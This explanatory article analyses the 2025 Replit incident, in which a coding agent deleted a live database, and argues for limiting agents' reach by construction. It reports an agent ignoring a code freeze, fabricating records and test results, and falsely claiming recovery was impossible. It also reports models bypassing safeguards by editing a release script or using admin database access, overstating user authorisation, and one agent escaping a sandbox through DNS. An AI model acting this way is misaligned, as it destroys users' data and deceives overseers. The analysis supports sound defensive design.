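# Separating development and production for coding agents after the 2025 Replit database deletion

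## The July 2025 deletion and the shared database behind it

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a company that sells software for building apps, deleted the live database of an app owned by Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies who was posting about the project daily on X. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing. Replit responded by splitting the single database behind each of its apps into a *development* database for the agent and a *production* database for the app's users. Software teams were separating development from production long before language models could write code. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the split would prevent such deletions "categorically". Whether that claim is justified depends on what else still connects an agent in development to the live app.

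### Agents, databases and environments

A coding agent connects a large language model (a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next) to software that acts on the model's output. The user types a request in ordinary language. The model generates code or a command, the software saves the code or runs the command and returns the result to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished. According to Real Python, Replit's agent can change code, manage packages (ready-made components that an app uses), update databases and roll back edits. A person reviews a command before it runs only if the software around the model requires it.

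Replit began in 2016 as a website where beginners could run code in a browser. Today, according to Platformer, a customer types a sentence and the agent designs, writes, tests, deploys and hosts the app. Some customers have never programmed, and Replit says in its documentation that people do not have to be developers to start building. This way of working is usually called *vibe coding*, and Replit's website advertised the product as "the safest place for vibe coding", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Replit supplied the agent, the database and the hosting, and chose the defaults for all of them, which customers with no engineering background had little reason to ask about.

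An app keeps its records in a *database*, which arranges them in tables. A table of executives, for example, might have one row for each person and one column for each fact, such as a name or an employer. The *schema* is the database's structure, meaning its tables, its columns and the constraints that entries must satisfy, but not the data itself. Changing the schema can still destroy data, because removing a column removes every entry in it. Replit supplies a database with every app by default. To act on the database, a program needs a *credential*, which is a password, token or connection string that gives access to whoever holds it. A connection string is a line of text that typically contains the database's address, a user name and a password. A database generally treats a person, an app and a language model alike if they present the same credential.

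A *development environment* is a copy of an app, with its own database, in which people or agents make and test changes. The *production environment* is the published app and the database that holds its users' real data. *Publishing* is Replit's word for releasing the current version of an app to those users. Replit says in its current documentation that development data can include test accounts, sample records or incomplete content, so losing it does little harm. In July 2025, a Replit app had an editor with a preview and a separate published version, but both used the same database, so the app had no proper development environment by the definition above.

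### Lemkin's experiment and the freeze

Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community and events business for people who sell software as an online service, and invests through a Palo Alto fund of the same name. Gil's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* reports that he began posting about Replit on 11 July, with the rough goal of a working app in 30 days. The app was a front end (the screens users see and click) for a database of business contacts. Lemkin built it entirely on Replit, with Replit's own database and agent, according to a Fast Company interview with Masad quoted in a University of Alicante blog post, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The Stack reported that the agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Lemkin described the work as more addictive than any video game. CPO Magazine reported that he ran up $607 in usage charges in about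 a week, on top of a subscription costing $25 or $35 a month.

The agent was damaging the data well before it deleted any. Gil reports that by day four (13 July by TechTarget's count), it had overwritten parts of the app while fixing bugs, generated false reports, invented people and begun overwriting the company's database with fake entries. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) gives the number of fictional users as 4,000 but no date. On 17 July, day eight, Lemkin complained that the agent had spent the day covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and had misreported a unit test, a small automatic check that one part of a program works.

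Some coverage, including SFist's, presents the fabricated records as an attempt to hide the deletion. The records from day four cannot have served that purpose, because they were created about four days before the deletion. They were a separate harm, and arguably one that is harder to notice, since a table full of plausible false rows does not look broken.

By 17 July Lemkin had also declared a *code freeze*, a period in which nobody is to change an app. He forbade changes without explicit permission in replit.md, a text file in the project that holds standing directions for the agent. There he also required the agent to show every proposed change before implementing it, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. He gave the order in the chat too, where SaaStr, in its later account of the incident, counts eleven warnings in capitals.

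SaaStr ties those eleven warnings to unauthorised code changes during the freeze, so they are good evidence that the agent kept editing after repeated orders to stop. They show less clearly that Lemkin had specifically forbidden the command he later blamed for the loss, though the directive in replit.md was broad enough to cover it.

### The deletion and the recovery

Lemkin announced the deletion on 18 July, in a post headed day nine that describes the day before. He wrote that he and the agent had rewritten the app's core pages and made them much better, and that the agent had then deleted the production database. This places the deletion late on 17 July, which probably explains why Gil assigns it to day eight and other reports to day nine. In another post, quoted in Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again*, Lemkin wrote that there would be "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted his database since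 his last session, which suggests that he came back to the project and found the data missing. He then questioned the agent and posted screenshots of its replies.

Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* shows that the exact figures for the lost records, 1,206 executives and 1,196 or more companies, come from one of those replies. SaaStr later used the same numbers. That lends them some support, since Lemkin's team could have checked them against the restored database, but SaaStr does not mention making a count.

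When discussing recovery, the agent said that it had destroyed all database versions and that Replit's *rollback*, which returns a project to a saved state called a *checkpoint*, did not support databases. This was false. The same day, 18 July, Lemkin posted that Replit had been wrong and that the rollback had worked. Accounts agree that the data was recovered but differ on who restored it. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while Fast Company credits Replit. SFist reports that Replit confirmed a restore from backup and attributed the agent's claim to hallucination, meaning fluent model output with no basis in fact.

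Several reports wrongly suggested that the deletion could not be rolled back. In *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, Athrappully (2025) wrote that Lemkin could not roll back the changes, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described a deletion "without warning or rollback". The agent had told Lemkin the same thing before he tried the rollback. NDTV and Gil's headline also refer to the loss of a code base, but the agent had deleted data.

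Lemkin's permanent loss was mostly time, and it is hard to tell how much. heise online puts it at around 100 hours of work, but SaaStr reports that he had spent 100 hours on the whole project before the deletion, and it is hard to see why he would have lost all of that when the data was restored. heise online also notes his remark that this was a demo app, though one with real data. The Stack called it a pet project and thought "production" was a rather grand term for it.

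The Stack was harder on Lemkin than most, and saw the episode largely as a case of a user trusting a language model over the manual. Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that returns an app to a previous checkpoint, including database changes, so anyone who had read it would have known to doubt the agent's claim. Lemkin partly agreed, telling Fortune that if he had known then what he now knew about these systems, he would have challenged the claim and found out that it was wrong.

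This seems a fair criticism of how he handled the recovery, but Masad acknowledged that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation, and a product marketed as handling the technical side encourages customers to ask the agent technical questions. The guide was also less reassuring than The Stack suggests, describing the rollback as affecting "your entire development environment". A user who believed that his live data was stored elsewhere could reasonably have wondered whether that included it. The criticism also does not apply to the deletion itself, which reading about rollbacks would not have prevented.

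### Which command, and why

The only command that any account names is `npm run db:push`, which appears in the agent's replies in Lemkin's screenshots, quoted by both LatestLY and heise online. `npm run` starts a script that the project has defined. In projects that use Drizzle, a tool for describing and managing databases in JavaScript programs, a script called `db:push` conventionally compares the schema in the code with the schema in the database and alters the database to match the code. This can destroy data, for example if the code no longer describes a table that the database still holds.

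The fullest version of the reply, in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, does not fit this explanation well. According to that version, the database already appeared empty before the agent ran the command, and the agent treated the command as safe because Drizzle had reported "No changes detected". If both statements are true, the push had nothing to apply and the data had already been lost some other way. If either is false, there is little reason to trust the rest of the reply. SaaStr's account also puts the empty query results before the destructive commands, and does not explain what had emptied the database. Nobody has published the database's logs, which would settle the matter.

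The agent may have deleted the data with an earlier command that it did not mention. Or the queries may only have appeared to return nothing (a connection error can look like that), and the push then deleted the data. The available evidence does not favour either explanation.

The agent's replies also included the claim that it had "panicked". Headlines and later retellings repeated the word, and SaaStr uses it too, in quotation marks. The claim is generated text and is not reliable evidence of the cause. When a user asks a language model why it did something, the model produces an explanation that fits the conversation so far, whether or not it matches the computation that led to the action. Torsten Volk, an analyst whom TechTarget interviewed, made the general point that such a model predicts what sounds right.

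Lemkin's questions made a confession the most likely reply. Tom's Hardware reproduces one in which he asked whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a code and action freeze. The agent agreed with each part of the question and added detail. When prompted, it then rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. In the same series of exchanges, the agent falsely claimed that recovery was impossible, which is direct evidence that its fluent, specific statements about this database could be wrong.

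The evidence that the agent deleted live data is strong, but only the agent's own account identifies the particular command. Masad wrote that Replit's agent, working in development, had deleted data from the production database. Replit ran the servers and had no obvious reason to invent such an admission, though he made it only two days after Lemkin's posts and before the internal investigation he promised in the same statement. Lemkin reported the missing data, the freeze and the successful rollback, but, as The Stack points out, he posted neither his exact prompts nor the full sequence of events.

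### One database for the preview and the live app

Whichever command it was, it could destroy live data because development and production shared one database. In the opening of its post announcing the change, as carried by PulseAugur, Replit said its apps had until then used "a single database for both development and live customer data". heise online also describes one database for preview, testing and production.

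The preview, where customers checked the agent's changes, used the same database as the published app. Once an app was published, the agent had access to real users' records whenever it ran a test command in the preview. If it emptied a table to restart a test, it would empty that table for everyone. This could happen without any safeguard failing or the agent bypassing a permission.

Lemkin had not known this. Considering whether it was at fault, SaaStr wrote that it never thought the preview and development databases would be "the same single database". The arrangement confused at least one other user. In a thread on Replit's user forum, *Development Database?*, a user asked where the production database was, because the database panel now had the label "Development Database" even though the database held live data from real users. The reply was that Replit had so far changed only the interface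 and was reportedly working on migrating existing apps. The user wrote back that they always felt nervous when the agent pushed changes to a database with live data in it, and tried to export the table first or make the changes by hand.

Replit's design made schema changes simple, because a change to a single database is live as soon as the agent makes it, and nobody has to work out how to repeat it on a second database without harming the data there. Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a summary of a post by Replit's engineers, gives this as the benefit of sharing and notes that sharing also created risk when customers deployed. That tradeoff is sensible for a prototype with no users but not for an app with real users, and Replit's customers could move from one stage to the other without having to choose again.

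### Masad's reply and the promised postmortem

Masad replied on X on Sunday 20 July that the deletion was unacceptable and should never be possible. He said his team had worked over the weekend and had begun rolling out automatic separation of development and production databases, with staging environments (copies of an app used for final checks before release) to follow. He added that Replit had backups and a one-click restore for a project's entire state. He promised a fix that would force the agent to search Replit's documentation, and a planning or chat-only mode to address what he called the "code freeze" pain. He said he had contacted Lemkin on Friday morning and would refund him and conduct a postmortem.

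Replit released the separate databases the next day, according to HackerNoon's *AI Coding Assistants Learn Some Manners with Read-Only Mode*. They were in beta at first, and heise online reported that all users would get them within weeks without having to do anything.

SaaStr's account, which came out after these announcements, lists five issues that "threw us off course". Masad's promises line up with them unevenly.

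| Issue in SaaStr's account | Masad's answer of 20 July |
|---|---|
| Development and production shared one database | Automatic separation of the two |
| The agent changed code during the freeze | A planning or chat-only mode |
| The agent gave false information, including that recovery was impossible | Nothing aimed at false statements in general; a forced search of the documentation should help with questions about Replit itself |
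| The agent had no access to documentation on backups and rollback | The same forced search |
| Users could not plan with the agent without exposing their code to changes | The planning or chat-only mode |

The false information and the missing documentation made the recovery harder but did not contribute to the loss. The freeze and the lack of a planning mode concern whether the agent obeys its user, and SaaStr doubted that a chat-only mode would truly enforce a freeze. Only the shared database determined what a disobedient or mistaken command could destroy. SaaStr concluded that the new arrangement would have kept its executive database isolated from the agent's work, "preventing the catastrophic deletion entirely". That conclusion is right for a command that reaches data only through the development database.

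Replit does not appear to have published a postmortem. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025) lists the topics of the company's follow-up post later that month as checkpoints and rollback, the separate databases, better use of documentation by the agent and the coming chat-only mode. The summary does not explain how the deletion happened. The Fast Company interview with Masad, billed as an account of what really happened, seems to be the nearest substitute, but its opening confirms the recovery without identifying a command. Replit may have finished its investigation and kept the findings internal. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the agent's version of events was even roughly accurate, or whether something other than a schema push emptied the database.

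Lemkin called the changes "mega improvements" and resumed using Replit within days, partly because he already knew the app. He has since released three vibe-coded products to real users, as he describes in SaaStr's *We've Now Shipped 3 Vibe Coded Apps to Production*. But he would not trust any such platform with SaaStr's ten years of published content, and he designed the new sites so that he doesn't have to. He had explained why on 22 July, when he warned that AI agents will touch any data they can, so anyone using them needs to "100% understand what data they can touch".

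## Instructions, permissions and protection by construction

Lemkin's advice to understand what data an agent can touch leaves open how to limit that access. A customer can tell the agent not to do something, add a check that can refuse the action, or never give the agent the means to do it. Vendors tend to call all of these guardrails, but they fail in different circumstances. To see how, suppose an agent generates the command `DROP TABLE customers`, which deletes a table of customers in SQL, the language that most databases accept.

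### One command against each limit

An *instruction* is text that the model receives along with the user's request, the code and the results of earlier commands. An instruction such as "never delete a table" makes the model less likely, often much less likely, to output `DROP TABLE customers`. If the model outputs the command anyway, the software runs it, and the database, which has no access to the conversation, deletes the table. Lemkin's eleven warnings in capitals were instructions, as were the written rules that an agent broke at PocketOS, a software company discussed again under credentials.

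A *permission check* is software that examines a command and can refuse to run it. It can be part of the agent's own software, for example as a request for the user's approval, or part of the database. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, only a table's owner and a few accounts with greater privileges can drop (delete) it. If an agent logged in as an ordinary user tries to drop the table, it gets an error message and the table remains, whatever text the model generated beforehand.

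The command that Lemkin's agent named, `npm run db:push`, contains no word for deletion, so a filter that searched the agent's commands for `DROP` would let it through, along with any deletions that Drizzle then made. A check inside the database acts on the deletion itself, but it can still be too narrow. An account that cannot drop a table may have permission to delete every row in it, and the owner would lose the same data.

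A check also fails if the agent can alter it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, describes an example from a simulated engineering task. A user asked the model to make emergency changes and release them directly from an unreviewed branch (a separate line of the code). The project had a safeguard that allowed production releases only from the main branch. The model edited the release script to add an exception, then tried to release through it. The user had arguably asked for this, but the safeguard was meant to block such requests, and it was in a file the agent could edit.

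OpenAI also tested what models do when Auto-review refuses a command. In this feature of its coding agent, Codex, a second model reviews commands that would run outside the sandbox and blocks those it rates unsafe. Each test run began at the moment of a refusal. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra never tried to get past the refusal, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, Sol exploited gaps in a badly configured setup.

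*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's September 2026 system card, reports a similar weakness in Mythos 5.1, which sometimes worked around broken permission checks, including by overstating what the user had authorised. In under 0.01% of cases it started further agents with their permission checks switched off.

The remaining option is to give the agent no credential for the live database and no other route to it, such as a program that would pass its commands on. If the agent then runs `DROP TABLE customers`, the command succeeds, but it deletes a table of test accounts in the development database, the only one the agent can log in to, and leaves the live table intact.

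An agent's *reach* is everything it can change with the credentials and tools available to it, regardless of its instructions. A protection holds *by construction* if it works whatever the agent decides, because the agent has no way to take the forbidden action. Keeping the live database out of reach is one such protection. A permission check with a fixed rule is another, provided that the agent can neither alter nor bypass the check. Auto-review is weaker, even when the agent leaves it alone, because it relies on another language model, which can misjudge a command. A person who approves commands all day can also misjudge one.

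Many products combine instructions, permissions and protection by construction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) describes extra prompt instructions that tell the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before it proceeds. On a user's own computer, Codex runs commands in a *sandbox*, enforced by the operating system, that by default blocks network access and limits file edits to the current project. The user can approve a command to run outside it. In the cloud, the agent works in a separate container on OpenAI's servers, so it cannot reach the user's own machine.

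OpenAI had also found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during a task. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. Like instructions, this training changes what the model is likely to do but not what it can access.

### Least privilege

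Computer scientists drew this distinction long before language models. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder examined how hardware and software can protect stored information from unauthorised use or modification. They listed eight design principles, several of which apply directly to coding agents.

The best-known principle is *least privilege*, which *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of university lecture slides, summarizes as operating with the minimal set of powers needed to get the job done. An agent redesigning an app's pages needs to edit code and test it on some data, but it does not need to delete live records, so it should not hold a credential that allows this. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the principle mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors. In the Replit case, it would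 have protected Lemkin's data regardless of why the agent tried to delete it.

*Fail-safe defaults* means forbidding anything that nobody has expressly allowed. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates it with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and staff may use only in emergencies. For an agent, the principle calls for a list of allowed commands instead of a list of banned ones. Someone who bans `DROP TABLE` but forgets `db:push` discovers the mistake after the data is gone, whereas forgetting to allow a harmless command only makes the agent report an error.

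*Complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object. In another of OpenAI's simulated tasks, a user asked Astra to add fake users to a staging workspace, and the normal interface for adding members rejected the request. The model then used an administrative connection to create the memberships directly in the database, where no such check applied.

*Least common mechanism* advises designers to minimise whatever several users share and all depend on. Replit's shared database was a fairly pure violation.

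The list also includes *psychological acceptability*, meaning that protection must be easy enough to use that people apply it routinely. Sandboxes have trouble with this because they interrupt users' work. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a post on a personal blog about Codex, collects complaints from July 2026 about GPT-5.6 Sol. Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, reported that it had wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task. A developer, Bruno Lemos, lost a production database after the model ran "destructive integration tests" that he had not requested. According to the post, every such report came from someone using full-access mode with no sandbox. Social media complaints don't show how often such deletions happen, but these are consistent with the sandbox preventing them. They also show that some users will turn off a protection if they can.

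### Rate times exposure

It is tempting to think that a model which almost always obeys is safe enough. A made-up but plausible example suggests otherwise. Suppose an agent sends 200 commands a day to an app's live database, and one command in 100,000 is destructive and disobeys an instruction. That makes 73,000 commands a year and an expected 0.73 deletions. If each command is an independent draw, the chance of at least one deletion in the year is

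$$1-(1-0.00001)^{73{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-0.73} \approx 0.52$$

If an agent has 200 opportunities a day to delete data against instructions and avoids doing so 99.999% of the time, it is slightly more likely than not to cause at least one such deletion within a year. A platform with 10,000 such apps should expect about 7,300 a year. If the model became a hundred times more reliable, a single owner's risk would drop to about 0.7% a year, which many owners would accept, but the platform should still expect about 73 deletions a year.

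The 52% chance of at least one deletion in a year assumes that deletions are independent, which is doubtful because a model that has misread a situation will often keep acting on the misreading. The expected totals do not depend on this assumption. If deletions that violate instructions came in bursts of ten, the average app would still suffer 0.73 a year, but the chance of suffering any would fall to about 7%.

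For the platform, it matters more whether failures in different apps are linked, and they probably are, because the apps run the same model. If failures were independent, the yearly total across 10,000 apps would rarely differ from 7,300 by more than 200. Suppose instead that the rate is zero except for 3.65 days, when one faulty model release raises it to one in 1,000. Each owner's yearly risk is still 52%, but all 7,300 deletions fall within four days, and the platform's staff have to restore the data at the same time.

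Instructions and training affect the rate in this calculation. Removing the credential reduces the exposure to zero, because no command can then affect live data, so the rate no longer matters for that data.

### The case for relying on better models

Some would reply that agents' mistakes are becoming rarer so quickly that limits on what they can access will soon do more harm than good. This is a reasonable objection. Limits get in the way of useful work. For example, OpenAI first launched the cloud version of Codex with no network access, then let users turn it on, partly because agents needed to install or update packages that the user had overlooked. Companies already give senior engineers production credentials and rely on their judgement, and engineers also delete databases by mistake. If an agent made fewer such mistakes than the person it replaced, the live system would be safer than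 before, even without new limits.

Good judgement also prevents harms that a separate database cannot, such as sending a customer a misleading email or making an unauthorised payment. These actions have real effects even if the agent is working on a development database. Fixed rules cannot cover every destructive command either, as `db:push` illustrates.

Confinement may get weaker as models improve. On OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, whose targets include runtimes and the proxies that control outgoing traffic, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. If models get better at breaking the software that confines them, their inclination to stay inside it matters more.

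OpenAI takes a similar position. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model's own alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers and users intend, the "primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour, with monitoring as an added layer. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, tells customers they can delegate with greater confidence in the model's judgement. It cites a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra did so 0% of the time.

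### How often models take destructive actions

Published measurements support the claim that models are improving. Much of the evidence comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports three models' results on what Anthropic calls a destructive production evaluation. OpenAI's workplace test put models in realistic business software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but there was always a safe way to finish the task.

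| Test | What counts as a failure | Earlier models | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive production evaluation (*Reckless Agentic Behavior*) | A failure as Anthropic scored it | Opus 4.5: 25.0%; Opus 4.6: 8.2% | Mythos Preview: 0.8% |
| Workplace tasks (OpenAI) | A destructive action | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.9% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.0% |
| The same, with a written policy on when to ask the user (OpenAI) | A destructive action | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.0% |
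| Barriers such as "access denied" errors (OpenAI) | Looking for a way past the barrier | GPT-5.6 Sol: 64% | GPT-6 Astra: 19% |
| Past coding tasks, replayed (OpenAI) | A flag for serious misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.135% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.063% |

These are large improvements. The third row is good evidence that instructions work, because the written policy alone reduced Sol's rate of destructive actions to 0.0%, the same as Astra's.

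The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also measured the effect of a clearer instruction in simulated hacking exercises reported in the same card. When the stated scope did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the scope more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. It is unclear how far this result applies to real settings, because Astra often reasoned that the environment might be simulated.

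A figure of 0.0% in the table can stand for any rate below 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Even zero observed failures is weak evidence about rare events, because a tester needs about 300,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. OpenAI added a note to the card on 9 September saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. However, it built the workplace test to provoke failures, so rates in ordinary use could be well below those reported.

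The replayed coding tasks come closest to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, kept the earlier conversation, and had each model generate a new final turn. Another model simulated the results of the tested model's commands, and a monitor graded the turn from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Astra got 34 grade 3 flags, about one per 1,600 tasks, and Sol got 73, while neither model got a grade 4 flag.

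At Astra's rate, a customer who gave an agent ten such tasks a day would see about two serious flags a year. Many of those flags would have nothing to do with deletion, and OpenAI warns that its internal traffic is not a direct measure of safety elsewhere. Still, the rate seems too high to ignore. It also combines different kinds of misbehaviour, some of which were flagged less often for Astra than for Sol, while searching out credentials was flagged more often.

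### A newer model that was worse at staying in scope

The argument from better models also assumes that each model will be at least as good as the last at avoiding reckless or destructive actions. Anthropic's results are already a little uneven. The company reported that Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer such actions than Opus 4.7. But in June 2026 it found that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview in its behaviour tests, and wrote that Mythos 5 does "sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions".

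On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The company had planned to release the model in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

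None of these reports gives a score, so the size of the regression is unknown. The model probably regressed because it became more persistent. Jain said that it had improved on "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is finished, and that it is hard to keep an agent in scope while letting it push through obstacles. A refused permission and a bug can both appear to the model as an error message that keeps it from finishing a task, so training it to persist through bugs may well make it persist through refusals too. If so, there is no reason to expect obedience to improve automatically with capability.

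OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra and did not ship it, so a defender of better models could fairly answer that the process worked in that case. But GPT-5.6 Sol did ship, and *The Agentic Blast Radius* notes that OpenAI's system card had classed unauthorised destructive actions as severity-3 misalignment in June, a month before users reported their deletions. A customer on a platform such as Replit may not choose which model the agent runs on and cannot check the vendor's tests, but can more easily find out whether the agent holds a password to the live database.

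Coding agents also lose little without direct access to a live database, at least while they are building and testing, because a copy will usually do. The argument that restricting access makes agents less useful is much stronger when the work requires the live database.

The weakest part of the case for protection by construction is the assumption that the boundary has no gaps. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run that was meant to have no internet access got out through a flaw involving DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. An agent that is looking for a way out is harder to contain than a mistaken deletion, because it will search for other routes, but containing either one depends on someone having found every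 route. After the escape, OpenAI paused tool use by its most capable models until it had further precautions in place, rather than relying on the models' judgement. It had already tightened isolation around Astra, which it calls its most aligned model.

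## How Replit separated the development and production databases

Replit's main response to the deletion was to give each app separate development and production databases and connect the agent only to the development one. New apps now get this setup automatically. Some older apps didn't get it until June 2026, and an owner can still undo the separation by saving a password in the wrong place.

### One variable with two values

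Replit supplies an app's database connection string through `DATABASE_URL`, an *environment variable* (a named value that a program reads from the system it runs on). According to Replit, this variable holds the development database's connection string in the customer's workspace, the shell (a command line inside the workspace) and the agent's sessions, and the production database's connection string in the published app.

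The app runs the same code in development and production. Code that connects using `DATABASE_URL` reaches test accounts when the agent runs it and real customers' data when the published app runs it, so nobody has to edit the code before a release. Drizzle projects usually take their connection string from this variable too. If an agent ran `npm run db:push` today in an app with the default setup, the command could still destroy tables, but only in the development database.

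Replit creates the production database when the owner first publishes the app, if the development database contains data. The owner can choose to start production with a copy of that data. After that, data changes in one database do not affect the other. For example, a customer who signs up on the live site does not appear in the development database, and a row that the agent deletes in development stays in production. Publishing does apply schema changes to production, once the owner approves them.

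The two databases also run on different companies' servers. According to Replit's *Production Databases*, production runs on Neon, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, while development databases created since 4 December 2025 run on Replit's own infrastructure, which it calls Helium. If both were on one server under one account, a command with the wrong database name could reach live data. With two providers, the command would also need a different address and password. The drawback is that the environments no longer behave identically. Neon requires encrypted connections and Helium does not use them, so code that requires encryption works in the published app but fails in the workspace.

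Since February 2026, the agent has been able to query the production database in read-only mode, according to Replit's release notes, *February 13, 2026* (2026). It queries a *read replica*, a continuously updated copy that programs can read but not change. Very recent changes can take a moment to appear there. PostgreSQL rejects any attempt to write to a replica, whichever account makes it. This protection is stronger than a read-only setting on an ordinary connection, because some of those settings are only defaults that a program can switch off.

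The restriction applies to the agent but not to the owner, who can change or delete live records by hand in Replit's Database tool. The tool opens the production database in read-only mode, so the owner must first turn on a setting called Enable Editing.

### Why a product for beginners had one database

Keeping development and production separate is an old practice. ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, includes a control on separating development, testing and production. NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, includes one on testing changes in a separate environment before they reach the operational system. Replit used a single database partly because it made schema changes easy, and partly because many of its customers did not know there was a distinction between development and production.

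In the forum thread *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, a self-described beginner had published an accounting app to beta testers and wanted to build a large new feature without disturbing them. An experienced user replied that the difference between development and production was one of the things non-technical people asked about most on Replit's forum. This user thought Replit was releasing the tools with little explanation of why or how to use them.

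The beginner had already tried to set up separate databases by following an online guide. In the process, the agent deleted the app's database, the kind of loss that separation was meant to prevent. The beginner recovered the database and gave up on the separation for the time being. This is a strong argument for making separation the default, since the customers who need it most are poorly equipped to set it up themselves.

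Some customers did not want separate databases. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user accepted the reasons for the separation but found it annoying during rapid development and asked for the old arrangement back. One reply suggested telling Replit to use a single database, and another suggested giving the published app the development database's address and password. The second suggestion would work, but it would recreate the setup in which Lemkin lost his data.

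### The rollout from July 2025 to June 2026

Replit had probably planned the split before the deletion. Plushcap's summary of an undated Replit post on safe vibe coding lists separate databases among the features the company was introducing, along with App History, which shows earlier versions of an app. A Neon article about App History includes a user's post from 18 May 2025 praising Replit for restoring both code and database. If Replit announced the two features together, it had already been working on the separation for about two months when Lemkin's agent deleted the data, and Masad's team spent that weekend bringing forward planned work.

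According to Plushcap, the beta that opened on 21 July 2025 covered only new apps, and existing apps would be added later without any action by their owners. Digital Watch reported that each app initially started with an empty production database and that developers had to carry schema changes over manually. By 1 August, Replit had redesigned the database pane to make it easier to tell development from production, according to its release notes, *August 1, 2025* (2025).

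Replit began hosting new development databases on Helium on 4 December and made the new system the default for all new apps the next day. An app created since then has separate development and production databases from its first publication, if it has data to store.

Replit moves an existing app's older development database to Helium when someone opens the app in the editor. This one-time move can take from a few minutes to a few hours. Since the agent works in the same editor, the move should usually happen before the agent's next session. If it fails, the customer keeps working with the old database, and Replit tries again the next time someone opens the app.

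Moving the development database does not by itself give the published app its own database. For apps still on Neon, Replit tells the owner to turn on "Create production database" while publishing, so the migration still requires action from the owner. In *How to get PRODUCTION database?*, a user who had built a workplace app in July 2025 could still find only a development database in Replit and had signed up with Neon separately to hold the live data. Another user explained that the option was a checkbox under the advanced publishing settings.

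Replit may have migrated many other apps without their owners noticing, since people rarely post about migrations that go smoothly. But Replit gives no date by which every existing app had a production database, and its instructions imply that some apps lacked one.

| Kind of app | Database behind the published version | When it became separate |
|---|---|---|
| Created since December 2025 | Its own production database, which Replit creates automatically | At first publication |
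| Older app on Neon, option turned on | Its own production database | When the owner published with the option on |
| Older app on Neon, option never turned on | Possibly its development database | No general date |
| Copy of an older app that kept the original's connection string | The original app's development database | When the owner moved the data, or not at all if the database closed first, on 8 June 2026 |

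### Copied apps that shared a database

Replit lets customers copy an app, which it calls forking or remixing. Under the old system, the copy received the original's `DATABASE_URL` along with its code, so both apps and their published versions could share one database. An agent working on either app could delete the other's live records.

The beginner with the accounting app made such a copy to keep the new feature away from the testers, planning to delete it if the work went wrong. The user had been making large changes in the copy, "almost recklessly" in their own words, before noticing that some of them had appeared in the original app's database. The original gained some extra tables, but everything else still worked. The damage could easily have been worse, because the user believed the copy was isolated and so saw no reason to be careful.

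According to Replit, a published app is affected if its owner remixed it before 9 January 2026 from an app that had a database. New copies could apparently still end up sharing a database for more than five months after the separation launched.

Replit first planned to close the shared databases on 30 April 2026, according to an earlier version of its *Database Upgrade*, and later moved the date to 8 June. To avoid downtime or permanent data loss, it told owners to find out before the closure which database their published app used, export the data if necessary and republish with a new production database.

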